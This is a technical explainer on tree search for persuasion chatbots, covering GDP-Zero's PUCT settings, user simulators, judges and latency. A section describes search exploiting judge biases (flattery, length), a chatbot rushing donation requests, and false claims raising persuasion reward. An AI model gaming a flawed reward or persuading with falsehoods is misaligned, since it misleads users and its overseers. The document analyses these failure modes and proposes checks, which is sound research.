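With a gap of 0.4 and ten plays in total, the formula's upper limit on plays of the worse machine is 119, so it rules out nothing. The limit first falls below the total number of plays at about 288 plays, or about 7,100 if the gap is 0.1. A tree has one of these problems at every state, and each depends on the states below it.

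The bound describes the worst case, and a short search can do much better. Whether it does depends on details the theorem leaves out, such as the order in which the search tries moves and the value it assumes for untried moves.

### PUCT, and what GDP-Zero's program does

PUCT drops the rule that every move gets a try. Rosin proposed the idea in 2011, and AlphaGo and its successors made a variant of it standard:

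PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the prior, c is the exploration constant, and N(s) here is the total number of visits to all moves at that state. A move's bonus falls faster with its own visits under PUCT than under UCT, roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N. It also grows faster while the search visits other moves, as √N(s) instead of √ln N(s). Because the bonus is finite and proportional to the prior, a move to which the language model assigns a low probability can go untried for many simulations.

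The smoothed prior from the previous section gives 1/22 to an act that the model never named in its 15 answers. If c is 1 and the act's starting value is 0, its total score after N(s) visits to other acts is √N(s)/22. That score exceeds the score of an act worth 0.5 only after more than 121 visits, even if the other act has no bonus left. GDP-Zero's live test allowed only ten simulations per reply.

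In GDP-Zero's released program, which uithub's *GDP-Zero* reproduces as plain text, the bonus includes the prior in both the ordinary and the open-loop versions of the search. Yu and colleagues almost certainly omitted the prior from their printed formula by mistake. The two formulas behave very differently in a short search, as the example below shows.

The program also settles three smaller points:

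- Every untried act begins with a starting value, Q₀, which the developer sets. The first real result replaces it completely, so Q₀ affects whether the search tries an act but not what the search concludes about it.
- When no act has any visits, the program substitutes a tiny positive number for the visit total. The acts then differ very slightly in their bonuses, and the search begins with the act that has the highest prior.
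- The first call to the search function on a new state only sets that state up. Ten calls therefore produce nine visits to acts.

### Ten simulations, worked through

Suppose a planner can make a logical appeal, make an emotional appeal or ask a question. A language model assigns these acts priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and simulating them always returns outcomes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, so the act with the lowest prior has the best outcome. The planner makes ten visits using standard PUCT with c = 1, breaking ties in favour of the higher prior.

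The table gives the PUCT scores for logic, emotion and question, in that order, before each simulation. The starting value is 0 in one search and 0.6 in the other.

| Simulation | Scores, starting value 0 | Act tried | Scores, starting value 0.6 | Act tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | Logic | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | Logic |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10 | Logic | 0.50, 0.90, 0.70 | Emotion |
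| 3 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.14 | Logic | 0.62, 0.71, 0.74 | Question |
| 4 | 0.46, 0.52, 0.17 | Emotion | 0.72, 0.76, 0.99 | Question |
| 5 | 0.50, 0.80, 0.20 | Emotion | 0.80, 0.80, 0.97 | Question |
| 6 | 0.54, 0.72, 0.22 | Emotion | 0.87, 0.84, 0.96 | Question |
| 7 | 0.57, 0.68, 0.24 | Emotion | 0.93, 0.87, 0.95 | Question |
| 8 | 0.60, 0.66, 0.26 | Emotion | 0.99, 0.90, 0.94 | Logic |
| 9 | 0.62, 0.64, 0.28 | Emotion | 0.77, 0.92, 0.95 | Question |
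| 10 | 0.65, 0.63, 0.30 | Logic | 0.80, 0.95, 0.94 | Emotion |
| Total visits | 4, 6, 0 | | 2, 2, 6 | |

For example, before the second simulation, the logical appeal has one visit and a value of 0.2, so its score is 0.2 + 0.6 × √1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. In the first search, the unvisited emotional appeal's score is just its bonus, 0.3 × √1 / (1 + 0) = 0.3. In the second search, adding the starting value raises that score to 0.9.

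With a starting value of 0, the search chooses the emotional appeal without ever trying the question. If it continued, it would first try the question in the 34th simulation. With a starting value of 0.6, the search tries all three acts within three simulations, finds that the question is best and spends most of the remaining visits on it.

The version of PUCT that Yu and colleagues print, which omits the prior, also finds the question from a starting value of 0, with visits of 2, 3 and 5. UCT with λ at 1 gives 2, 2 and 6. So in this example the prior causes the failure, and raising the starting value fixes it. The example deliberately uses a prior that ranks the acts wrongly. If the language model had ranked them correctly, the search would have gone straight to the best one, and visits to the others would have been wasted.

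The starting value must be high enough, relative to the values the search is finding, for untried moves to be tried. At 0.25 the visits are still 4, 6 and 0, but at 0.5 the search first tries the question in the sixth simulation. Only the differences between values matter, so subtracting 0.6 from all three outcomes and starting at 0 would give the same visits as the second search. GDP-Zero's values run from −1, for a refusal to donate, to 1, for a donation. A starting value of 0 is therefore optimistic when the simulated listener is hostile but pessimistic when he is friendly, in which case the search is likely to keep choosing the first act that goes reasonably well.

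Programmers often leave the starting value of an untried move at 0 without much thought. In a game-playing program hosted by OpenI, the line that scores untried moves omits the value term and has the comment "Q = 0 ?". A more careful default is the estimated value of the current state, so that an untried act starts no better or worse than the conversation as it stands. GDP-Zero already computes this estimate whenever it adds a state to the tree.

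Another option is to add random noise to the prior. OpenDILab's *Tree Search* documents a library for the game-playing program MuZero. The library's default settings give noise a weight of 0.25 at the root of the tree, so an act with a prior of 0.1 would end up with a prior between 0.075 and 0.325. Developers use this noise mainly to add variety to training games. In a live conversation, it would sometimes lead the search to try a neglected act, but it would also waste some simulations.

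### What GDP-Zero's starting values did

Yu and colleagues tried three starting values with ten simulations per reply. ChatGPT judged whether GDP-Zero's reply or ChatGPT's own unplanned reply was more persuasive, over 154 turns from 20 conversations. The results are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Starting value | Win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
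| 0 | 50.86% | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 57.79% | 2.95 |
| 0.50 | 53.03% | 2.00 |

The order fits the worked example. With a starting value of 0, the search may neglect good acts. At 0.50, the score for a positive reaction, it may try nearly every act at every state and have no simulations left to look further ahead. The improvement at 0.25 would also take little compute, since 50 simulations with a starting value of 0 scored 59.32%, only slightly more than the score at 0.25.

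However, three runs are too few to establish that pattern. The gap between 0 and 0.25 is 6.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. That would be decisive with many runs, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A t-test that allows for this puts the result close to the usual 5% threshold, and whether it passes depends on which formula for the standard deviation Yu and colleagues used. The gap between 0.25 and 0.50 is 4.8 points, with a standard error of 2.1, which is well short of the threshold. The gap between 0 and 0.50 is only 2.2 points.

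The spread between runs also understates the uncertainty, because every run used the same conversations. A different set of 154 turns could easily move a win rate near 50% by four points. The 6.9-point gap is about 11 turns. A sample evaluation on the project's GitHub page, *GDP-Zero*, has 91 wins, 2 draws and 61 losses, which the program scores as a win rate of 59.09%. Draws therefore count against the planner, and 50% is not exactly the break-even point.

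Yu and colleagues also chose among the settings and measured them on the same turns, which tends to overstate how well the top-scoring setting works. Raising the starting value from 0 to 0.25 probably helped on these conversations, but the data do not show that 0.25 is the best value, and there is little reason to expect it to suit another task or judge. A developer could choose the starting value on some conversations and test it on others.

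### The exploration constant depends on the reward's scale

The exploration bonus and the value are added together, so they must be similar in size. Suppose the planner in the worked example starts untried acts at a value of 0 and keeps c at 1, but its judge scores out of 10, with outcomes of 2, 5 and 9. The search tries the logical appeal first and gets 2. Over ten simulations, no other act's bonus rises above 0.9, so the logical appeal gets every visit.

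Now suppose the outcomes are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. The bonus swamps these small differences, and the visits are 6, 3 and 1, which is exactly the ratio of the priors. The acts and their relative merits are the same in all three cases:

| Outcomes | Visits (logic, emotion, question) |
|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 4, 6, 0 |
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 | 6, 3, 1 |

If the rewards become ten times larger, the exploration constant and the starting value must too. Developers can easily overlook this when they change the reward. A constant that works when the reward is a classifier's probability, which never exceeds 1, has almost no effect when the reward is the number of words in the user's message. Adding up rewards over more turns has a similar effect, which is why Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem includes the horizon in the bonus.

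Published constants are therefore hard to compare. Yu and colleagues use c = 1 with values from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to c = 0.5 with values from 0 to 1. OpenDILab's default for MuZero is 1.25. MuZero rescales the values in its tree to between 0 and 1, so it can use the same constant for games with very different scoring systems. A dialogue planner could rescale its values using the lowest and highest seen so far, though after two or three simulations that range is mostly noise.

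Adjusting values for a judge's uncertainty can also change their scale. Zhu and colleagues reduce each value according to how unsure the judging model is of it. At 50% confidence, where uncertainty is greatest, a value keeps only 31% of its size. This stops uncertain scores from guiding the search, but it also makes the exploration bonus relatively larger wherever the judge is unsure.

### Choosing the final move by visits or by value

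If the planner sends the move with the highest average value when the simulations run out, it may pick a worse move, because an average may come from a single simulation. Suppose one move has a true value of 0.6 and six visits, another has a true value of 0.4 and one visit, and individual results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The worse move will have the higher average about 27% of the time.

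Visit counts guard against this. A move collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well. After a lucky first result, the search returns to the move, and the later results usually bring its average down. In a long search, the most visited move is nearly always the most valuable one.

In a very short search, though, visit counts partly reflect the prior. If the first search in the worked example had stopped after five simulations, the logical appeal would have had three visits and a value of 0.2, and the emotional appeal two visits and a value of 0.5. Choosing by visits would have picked the logical appeal, the worse act, because the search started there.

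Some programs compromise by choosing the highest-value move among those with a minimum number of visits, or by searching a little longer when the two rules disagree. In conversation, the second option has the advantage of spending extra time only on replies where the choice is unclear.

GDP-Zero chooses the act with the most visits and then its highest-value wording, but it estimates each wording's value from few results. If the chosen act has six visits and three stored wordings, each wording has about two results on average. Having so few results matters less for the wording than it would for the act, because all three wordings express the same act.

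Yu and colleagues also give a more general rule, in which the planner chooses each move with a probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count. The temperature τ controls how strongly the planner favours the most visited move. For visit counts of 2, 2 and 6, the most visited move has a 60% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and an 82% chance at 0.5. This chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. Random choice is useful for generating varied training conversations, but there is little reason to send a real user a reply that the search ranks second.

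### Reading the visit counts

A log of the visits to each first move in a search shows whether the exploration constant is roughly right. If one move has nearly all the visits and several have none, the search may have explored too little, or it may have correctly identified a much better move. To find out which, a developer can repeat the search with a higher constant or starting value. If a move that had no visits then wins, the original search was too narrow.

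With too much exploration, visit counts depend little on the moves' values. Under UCT, the counts are nearly equal even when some moves score far better than others. Under PUCT, they resemble the prior, as in the 6, 3 and 1 above, so a planner that chooses by visit count will send the reply the language model would have suggested without any search.

The log should show each move's visit count next to its value. GDP-Zero's program stores starting values in the same place as measured ones, so a move listed at 0.25 may have earned that score or may never have been simulated. A single search with seven moves and ten simulations is too small to interpret, so it is better to add up the counts over a few hundred turns. If the search almost never tries a move over those turns, the developer can force one simulation of it at a sample of states to check whether its low prior is justified.

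## Simulating the user's replies and scoring where they lead

The rules for dividing simulations assume that the score at the end of each simulation is informative. In a dialogue planner, that score depends on language models' predictions of what the user would say to each reply and how well the resulting conversation is going. If either prediction is systematically wrong, extra simulations only increase the planner's confidence in the wrong reply.

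### How one odd answer misleads the search

If the simulator gives an answer that the real user would never give, every turn that follows is unrealistic too. This is called compounding error. If each simulated answer has a 90% chance of being realistic, a conversation of five exchanges has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of staying realistic throughout.

Storing the simulated answers in a tree makes this worse. In what Yu and colleagues call closed-loop search, each node in the tree holds the chatbot's line and one simulated answer, and every later simulation that reaches the node continues from that fixed text.

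In the dentist example, reply B earns 0.4 for asking what puts the user off, and another 0.9 if he opens up. If only 30% of such users would open up, B is worth 0.67 on average, less than the 0.8 for reply A. A closed-loop search draws one answer to B and keeps it. In 30% of searches, the simulated user opens up in that answer, so B's value comes out near 1.3 and the planner wrongly sends B. More simulations would not help, because they would all continue from the same answer.

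Open-loop search stores only the sequence of moves at each node, such as "question, then emotional appeal". The planner regenerates the texts whenever a simulation passes through that node. An odd answer therefore affects only one simulation, and B's average moves towards 0.67 as simulations accumulate.

However, an open-loop node mixes users who need different treatment. Suppose that after a question about a charity, half of users are friendly and half are hostile. Asking for a donation next scores 0.9 with friendly users and −0.5 with hostile ones, while an emotional appeal scores 0.3 with both. Open-loop search keeps one average per move, so asking scores 0.2, the appeal scores 0.3, and the opening question is valued at 0.3. In the real conversation, the planner would have the user's answer before choosing, so it could ask the friendly users and appeal to the hostile ones, for an average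 of 0.6. Open-loop search therefore tends to undervalue questions, whose main benefit is that the chatbot can adapt to the answer.

A search could avoid this by giving each of several simulated answers its own branch and follow-ups. Each branch would then get only a fraction of the simulations, so averaging is probably the better compromise when there are 10 or 20 in total.

### GDP-Zero's cache of conversations

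GDP-Zero limits how many times it regenerates replies at each node. Each node has a cache that holds up to k versions of the conversation, called histories. Until the cache is full, each simulation that reaches the node adds a new chatbot line and a new user answer. After that, the planner picks one of the stored histories at random and continues from there.

A small cache reduces the effect of an odd answer but doesn't remove it. With a single stored answer to reply B, the planner overrates B 30% of the time. With three, it overrates B if at least two are confessions, which happens 22% of the time. With two, the error rate rises to 51%, because one confession is enough to lift B's average to 0.85. Even with 20 stored answers, the error rate is still 11%.

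GDP-Zero also computes the prior at each node only once, when it first expands the node, from the history it has at that moment. If that history contains a strange answer, the resulting prior steers all later simulations too.

GDP-Zero also takes its final wording from the cache, using the history with the highest average value. But each history pairs a line with only one simulated answer, so a line can be chosen because that answer happened to be favorable. Generating several answers to each line would make the comparison fairer but require more calls to the model.

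Yu and colleagues varied the cache size k with ten simulations per reply. GDP-Zero's win rate against unplanned ChatGPT was 49.57% with k = 1, 51.30% with k = 2 and 50.86% with k = 3. The standard deviations between runs were 1 to 2 points, so there is no clear evidence that a larger cache helps. Ten simulations divided among seven acts seldom reach the same node more than two or three times, so the cache has little effect.

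In their Appendix C, they replaced open-loop search with closed-loop search, this time with 20 simulations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which ChatGPT preferred each method's line to the human persuader's original:

| Method | Codex writes the lines | ChatGPT writes the lines |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 38 | 87 |
| Closed-loop search | 39 | 88 |
| Open-loop search | 45 | 91 |

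Closed-loop search gained only about one point over no search. Open-loop search gained about seven points with Codex and four with ChatGPT, so regenerating the replies accounts for most of the benefit of planning in this test. The test covered only 154 turns, so a difference of three points is about five turns. Still, the ordering was the same with both models, and compounding error would produce that ordering.

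### Turning a simulated conversation into a number

When a simulation reaches a new node, GDP-Zero has to estimate how close the simulated person is to donating. It does so in four steps:

1. The planner adds a line to the end of the simulated conversation: "Would you be interested in donating to Save the Children?"
2. The language model, playing the other person, answers this question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
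3. Each answer carries one of five labels, from "no donation" to "donation", and each label has a score between −1 and 1.
4. The average of the ten scores is the value of the new node.

Here is an invented set of ten answers:

| Label | Score | Number of answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No donation | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Negative reaction | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Neutral | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Positive reaction | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
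| Donation | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The scores add up to 2, so the value is 0.2. Backpropagation then passes this number up the path.

Ten answers give a rough estimate. The scores in this example have a standard deviation of 0.63, so the standard error of their average is 0.2, as large as the average itself. Halving the standard error would take 40 answers. All the answers also follow the same simulated conversation, so if an earlier turn was unrealistic, adding answers makes the estimate more precise without making it apply to real users.

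The scale reflects a judgement about what counts as success. Six donations and four refusals average 0.2, and so do four positive reactions and six neutral ones, even though the second set brings the charity no money. The value measures how favourable the replies are on average, with two positive reactions worth one donation, although Yu and colleagues describe it as the probability of success. A fundraiser who cared only about donations would score everything else as 0.

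The added question also measures how the person would respond if asked now. GDP-Zero does no rollout, so it looks only as far ahead as the tree extends. A dialogue act that makes a donation more likely several exchanges later doesn't score higher for it unless the person already sounds more receptive.

### Simulated users are too easy to talk to

Most dialogue planners simulate the user by prompting a language model. Because these models have been trained to be helpful assistants, they tend to play users who are helpful too. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), only 1.0% of the messages that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 15.3% of real people's messages. Another simulator, UserLM-8b, gave 4.8 identifying details per message, such as order numbers, while people gave 2.6. A chatbot that does well with simulated customers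 can therefore still fail with real ones who provide less information.

For planning, it matters more that simulated answers change with the chatbot's move than that they are realistic on average. Suppose real users would accept reply A 70% of the time and reply B 50% of the time. A simulator that accepts both 60% of the time has the right average but gives the search no way to identify A as the better reply.

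*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) tests for this problem using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The test cuts each conversation off, has a simulator write the user's next message, and compares it with what the real user wrote. When the assistant disagreed, the main simulator, a GPT model, changed its level of pushback far less than real users did and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real behaviour. Showing the main simulator examples of real replies did not help, but a prompt that limited its knowledge restored some sensitivity to disagreement. Any developer with logs of real conversations can run a similar comparison before building a planner.

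Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured whether more realistic user simulators lead to better chatbots. They trained several copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and changed only the simulator that played the user. One simulator was a language model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages people wrote in WildChat.

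Next, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants at once, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% of comparisons with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

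Tests with simulated users gave a very different picture. These are the average scores out of 100 from the judges that Suh and colleagues used in training:

| Simulator in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

People saw no improvement from one of the two kinds of training, but a developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have concluded that both worked equally well and improved the assistant by 20 points. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator made no significant difference. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the trained assistant's win rate against the original from 68.4% to 75.0% on WildBench, a benchmark made from real requests.

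Suh and colleagues studied training, not tree search, and their participants did only writing tasks. The choice between the two simulators made no significant difference on mathematics and coding questions from WildBench. But a planner depends on its simulator in much the same way as training does, because it sends whichever reply leads to the best simulated results.

### Simulated users who resist, and users whose minds change

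Persuasion is particularly hard to simulate because an agreeable simulator gives in too soon. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the simulated user as well as the chatbot. The paper's system, MASP, represents the user's state of mind as written beliefs, desires and intentions, with three numbers for receptiveness, commitment and mood. The chatbot earns reward for inferring this state accurately from the conversation and for moving the user towards the goal. The simulated user earns reward for resisting, but also for giving answers that a judge considers rational in that state of mind, which discourages blanket refusal.

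Liu and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure of success. The judge gives each of the user's answers +1 if it is rational and −1 if it is not, and a success counts only if the average up to that point is at least 0.7. A single irrational answer therefore disqualifies any success within the first six exchanges. On 99 charity conversations, with an easier and a harder simulated user, the percentages were:

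| Chatbot | Easier user: all successes | Easier user: rational successes | Harder user: all successes | Harder user: rational successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example dialogues only | 61.6 | 38.4 | 57.6 | 45.5 |
| With a planner, but no training against a resisting user | 67.7 | 43.4 | 61.6 | 38.4 |
| MASP | 85.9 | 55.6 | 78.8 | 56.6 |

For all three chatbots, more than a third of the successes with the easier user depended on some behaviour that the judge did not accept as rational. In a price-haggling task, MASP's success rate with the easier seller fell from 68.9% to 7.3% under the stricter measure. Ordinary success rates with simulated users are therefore unreliable. How much MASP improves rational success is uncertain. With the harder user, it led the chatbot trained only on examples by 11 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 24.

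*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also models the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, but uses explicit rules to control how they change. Its simulator, Cog-Sim, first classifies what the chatbot is doing. If the chatbot is trying to influence the user, a language model proposes a change in the user's beliefs, desires or intentions, and fixed rules based on theories of persuasion limit that change. If the chatbot is only asking for information or making conversation, the user's mood may shift, but their beliefs, desires and intentions stay the same. Cog-Sim can also save a user's state and return to it, so a search could try several replies from the same state.

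Ma and colleagues tested Cog-Sim by varying the strength of the messages its simulated users received. Each user started from the same point and received one of four messages, which in the charity task ranged from weak evidence to a concrete proposal. A judge scored the change in the user on a scale from 0 to 3. Between the weakest and strongest messages, Cog-Sim's average score rose from 1.12 to 1.87 for charity, from 0.60 to 1.55 for emotional support and from 0.23 to 2.01 for haggling. Simulators that relied on prompts alone changed less in the first two tasks. In haggling, their sharpest change came only when the buyer offered the full price.

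This is a good test for a planner's simulator because it measures whether a better argument gets a better response. It doesn't establish that real users would respond by the same amount, since the comparison included none. Training a chatbot with Cog-Sim raised its rate of lasting donation commitments from 42% to 46% of conversations. The same DeepSeek model ran both the simulator and the final evaluation. Ma and colleagues call for independent evaluators, tests with other simulators and studies with people.

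### Why more search can find the judge's mistakes

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so near-duplicate replies can bias a planner's choice. This overestimate can grow as the search compares more replies.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how quickly this happens. Suppose one of n candidates is better than the rest by an amount Δ, and the judge's scores contain random error with a standard deviation of σ. The highest score among the worse candidates will be too high by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This error equals the good candidate's advantage when

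n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ equals σ, some worse candidate can be expected to outscore the good one once the number of candidates passes a threshold between two and three. The threshold rises to about eight if Δ is twice σ, and to about 91 if Δ is three times σ. Making the judge more accurate therefore very quickly increases the number of candidates the search can usefully compare.

Random error of this kind wastes effort, but it can't by itself make the planner do worse than picking a reply at random, because the good candidate is still more likely to win than any other candidate. The planner can do worse than that only if errors consistently favour some kind of bad reply. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many simulations, which cancels random errors but not consistent ones. If a judge overrates flattery by 0.2, every simulation of a flattering reply includes the extra 0.2. Averaging doesn't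 remove a simulator's consistent faults either. If the simulated user gives in whenever the chatbot repeats a request, the search will favour replies that repeat requests.

Most of the direct evidence comes from reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answers. Dalal and colleagues ran beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step, on 5,975 questions. With a judge trained to assess reasoning steps, widening the search from one partial solution to four raised the accuracy of three language models by 3.4 to 8.9 points. With a cruder score, based on the probability each model assigned to its own text, one model's accuracy stayed level and the others' fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points. The largest drop is about one and a half times its standard error, so the difference between the two scoring methods is better supported than the decline.

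*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that when any of a broad class of methods uses an imperfect score to select among sampled answers, true quality first rises and then falls as selection becomes stricter. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, reports that widening a search can also reduce performance when the reward model is imperfect. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), search helped an agent complete tasks on websites even with a language model as judge, but the agent succeeded only 37.0% of the time, compared with 43.5% when the search used the true reward.

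One remedy is to treat the scores as approximate. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proposes keeping a set of partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, so that a single error is less likely to affect all of them. This method improved on ordinary score-guided search by 17% to 35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings. A dialogue planner could similarly keep different kinds of reply under consideration until late in the search.

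Evidence from dialogue is thinner, partly because conversations have no true score to compare with. Yu and colleagues found that when ChatGPT judged which replies were more persuasive, its preference had a correlation of 0.29 with a reply's length in words. They point out that longer replies may really be more persuasive, since a good argument takes space. Either way, a search guided by such a judge will favour longer replies, even if the developer never intended it to. If scores and lengths follow a normal distribution with that correlation, the best-scoring of five random replies will be about a third of a standard deviation longer than average, and the best of 50 about two thirds. With a standard deviation of 20 words, that means about 7 and 13 extra words respectively.

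When Liu and colleagues removed an opening phase in which MASP establishes the subject and finds out the user's view, the chatbot secured donations from the easier user slightly faster, in 3.8 exchanges on average instead of 4.1. Its overall success rate fell only slightly, from 85.9% to 82.8%, but its rate of rational successes fell by about half, from 55.6% to 28.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot learning to ask for a commitment before giving the user enough reason to make one. A search guided only by the overall success rate would barely penalize this shortcut.

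### Choosing what to maximise

Even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues, for example, reward long user messages, but people write more when they are angry or the chatbot has misunderstood them, as well as when the conversation interests them. If one reply would solve a user's problem and get the answer "Thanks", while a vague reply would make him explain the problem again in 60 words, a planner that maximises the length of user messages will send the vague reply.

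The simulator can add to this error. If it almost never writes short messages, as was true of GPT-4o in the comparison with real customers, the search won't reveal when a reply would leave a real user with nothing more to say. Developers who use length as a reward should at least cap it and combine it with a measure of whether the user got what they wanted. They should also read the conversations that score very highly, because those are the most likely to have scored well without meeting the goal.

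More seriously, GDP-Zero's reward measures willingness to donate, but not whether the chatbot's claims are true or whether the donor would later regret giving. Yu and colleagues warn that their method works for any goal and that someone could use it for unethical ones, such as scams.

An honest fundraiser faces a milder version of this problem, because a false claim may raise donations. Subtracting a penalty for false claims from the reward isn't enough if the gain can outweigh it. With a penalty of 0.5, a lie that turns a neutral listener (0) into a donor (1) still raises the reward by 0.5. Removing replies with false claims before the search compares the rest is safer, but it requires a reliable way to detect those claims. Developers can filter out unsafe content the same way, using a separate safety judge.

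### Checking the simulator and the judge

The simplest check is to test the finished planner with a simulator that played no part in the search. The planner should still show a gain, even if it is smaller. Liu and colleagues tested each chatbot with three simulated users and reported the worst result as well as the average. MASP's lowest success rate in the charity task was 73.7%, compared with 61.6% for the planner without adversarial training. A simulator trained on real messages makes a stronger test than another role-playing model, which may share the first simulator's tendency to agree.

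The evaluation also needs a different judge from the one used in training or search. Suh and colleagues used two models to score conversations during training, and three models from other companies to judge the assistants on WildBench. In GDP-Zero's automatic tests, ChatGPT both guided the search and judged the replies. GDP-Zero's win rate against unplanned ChatGPT rose from 50.65% with five simulations to 59.32% with 50, with no sign of the decline that over-optimisation can cause, but a bias that misled the search could also have raised the win rate. A more informative test would plot the guiding score and an independent judge's score as the number of simulations grows. If the guiding score keeps rising after the independent one has levelled off, the extra simulations are probably finding errors in the guiding score.

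Neither check replaces human readers, since different language models may share the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues asked people to label 425 of the user's turns in the charity task, and their labels matched the rationality judge's on 91.8% of these turns. But a judge that is accurate on ordinary replies can be much less accurate on those a search selects. Suppose one candidate reply in ten is good, and a judge gives the top score to 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. It is right about 94.5% of all replies, but out of 1,000 replies it gives the top score to 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so a third of the top-scoring replies are bad.

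Human reviewers should therefore read the replies the planner chose, along with the simulated answers that led to their high scores, and judge whether a real person would have answered that way and whether each reply deserved its score. A small sample is enough to reveal a common fault. If reviewers find no problems in 60 randomly selected winning replies, the true rate of problems is probably below 5%.

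## Fitting the search into the time a live conversation allows

A developer can check the simulator and the judge before anyone uses the planner, but the search runs while the user waits. In GDP-Zero's test with real people, the search took about 35 seconds per reply. Yu and colleagues warn that this delay may affect how persuasive people find the chatbot.

### What one GDP-Zero simulation costs

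A GDP-Zero simulation needs the fewest language model outputs, 27, when it adds a state one exchange into the future. The model writes the chatbot's line and the user's answer, names a next act 15 times to estimate the prior, and answers the donation question ten times to estimate the value. A deeper simulation may also require two new messages for each exchange it passes through, until the caches along the way are full.

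Ten simulations therefore need 250 short samples and at least 18 messages, since the first simulation only sets up the opening state. Yu and colleagues measured these times in 2023, using ChatGPT:

| Simulations | Time per reply | Time per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 s | 3.6 s |
| 10 | 36 s | 3.6 s |
| 20 | 75 s | 3.8 s |
| 50 | 740 s | 14.8 s |

The jump in the last row most likely comes from OpenAI's limit on how quickly a customer could send requests, which Yu and colleagues mention as a constraint. Extra model calls alone can't explain it. Each simulation adds one node, and each node generates at most three versions of its latest exchange, so the search averages between about one and three new exchanges per simulation. The number of calls per simulation therefore can't have quadrupled, although longer transcripts do slow each call a little. At the pace of the other rows, 50 simulations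 would take about three minutes. Chen and colleagues cite the 740 seconds as the time ordinary MCTS needs to plan reasonably well, which probably makes MCTS look slower than it is.

Writing the messages seems to take longer than drawing the prior and value samples, even though there are far fewer messages. With ten simulations, the search took 16 seconds when each node's cache held one version of the conversation, 29 seconds with two and 36 seconds with three. The number of samples is the same in all three cases, so the extra 20 seconds with three versions probably went on writing new dialogue. A larger cache brought no clear gain in win rate at ten simulations, so a developer using that many could halve the wait by keeping only one version.

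### What faster models and parallel calls can remove

The 25 samples in a simulation all depend on the same transcript, so a program can request them together and wait only for the slowest. But the chatbot's line, the user's answer and the samples have to be generated in that order, because each depends on what came before, so even the smallest simulation has three steps that can't overlap.

Suppose each step takes half a second. Setting up the opening state takes 0.5 seconds, and nine further simulations take at least 1.5 seconds each, so ten simulations take at least 14 seconds. Running three simulations at a time would reduce this to about five seconds. But simulations that run together can't use one another's results, and they may all pick the same move. With only ten simulations, running them all at once would make the search rely almost entirely on the prior. Parallel calls also don't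 reduce the cost, since the model still produces every output.

Yu and colleagues suggest reusing part of the tree after the real user answers. GDP-Zero's nodes store sequences of acts, so the tree would still contain the branch for the act the chatbot used. But the values in that branch are averages over several simulated answers, some quite unlike the real one, so they are better used as starting values for the next search than as evidence.

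There is little direct evidence of how much time newer models have saved. In 2026, Ling and colleagues ran a search in the style of GDP-Zero on Qwen3-4B, a small recent model, but reported only its success rate. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments, simulating six exchanges with an 8-billion-parameter model took 16.6 seconds on average, or nearly three seconds per exchange. A commercial service with better hardware would probably be faster. Still, these figures don't suggest that ordinary search with a language model has become fast enough for live chat. The other designs below instead avoid most of the calls to the model.

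### SCOPE: searching among vectors

SCOPE, Chen and colleagues' planner, uses a language model to write the candidate replies but not to simulate what follows. It plans in five steps:

1. The language model writes five candidate replies to the user's latest message.
2. An embedding model converts the conversation so far into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. It then does the same with each candidate added. The difference between the two vectors represents the candidate, as a movement from one point to another.
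3. A small trained network, the transition model, samples the point that the conversation might reach after the user's answer. A companion network samples the replies that the chatbot might give next, also as vectors.
4. A reward model scores each point. The reward for an exchange is the score after it minus the score before it.
5. MCTS runs on these points in the usual way, using UCT. When time runs out, SCOPE sends the candidate with the highest value.

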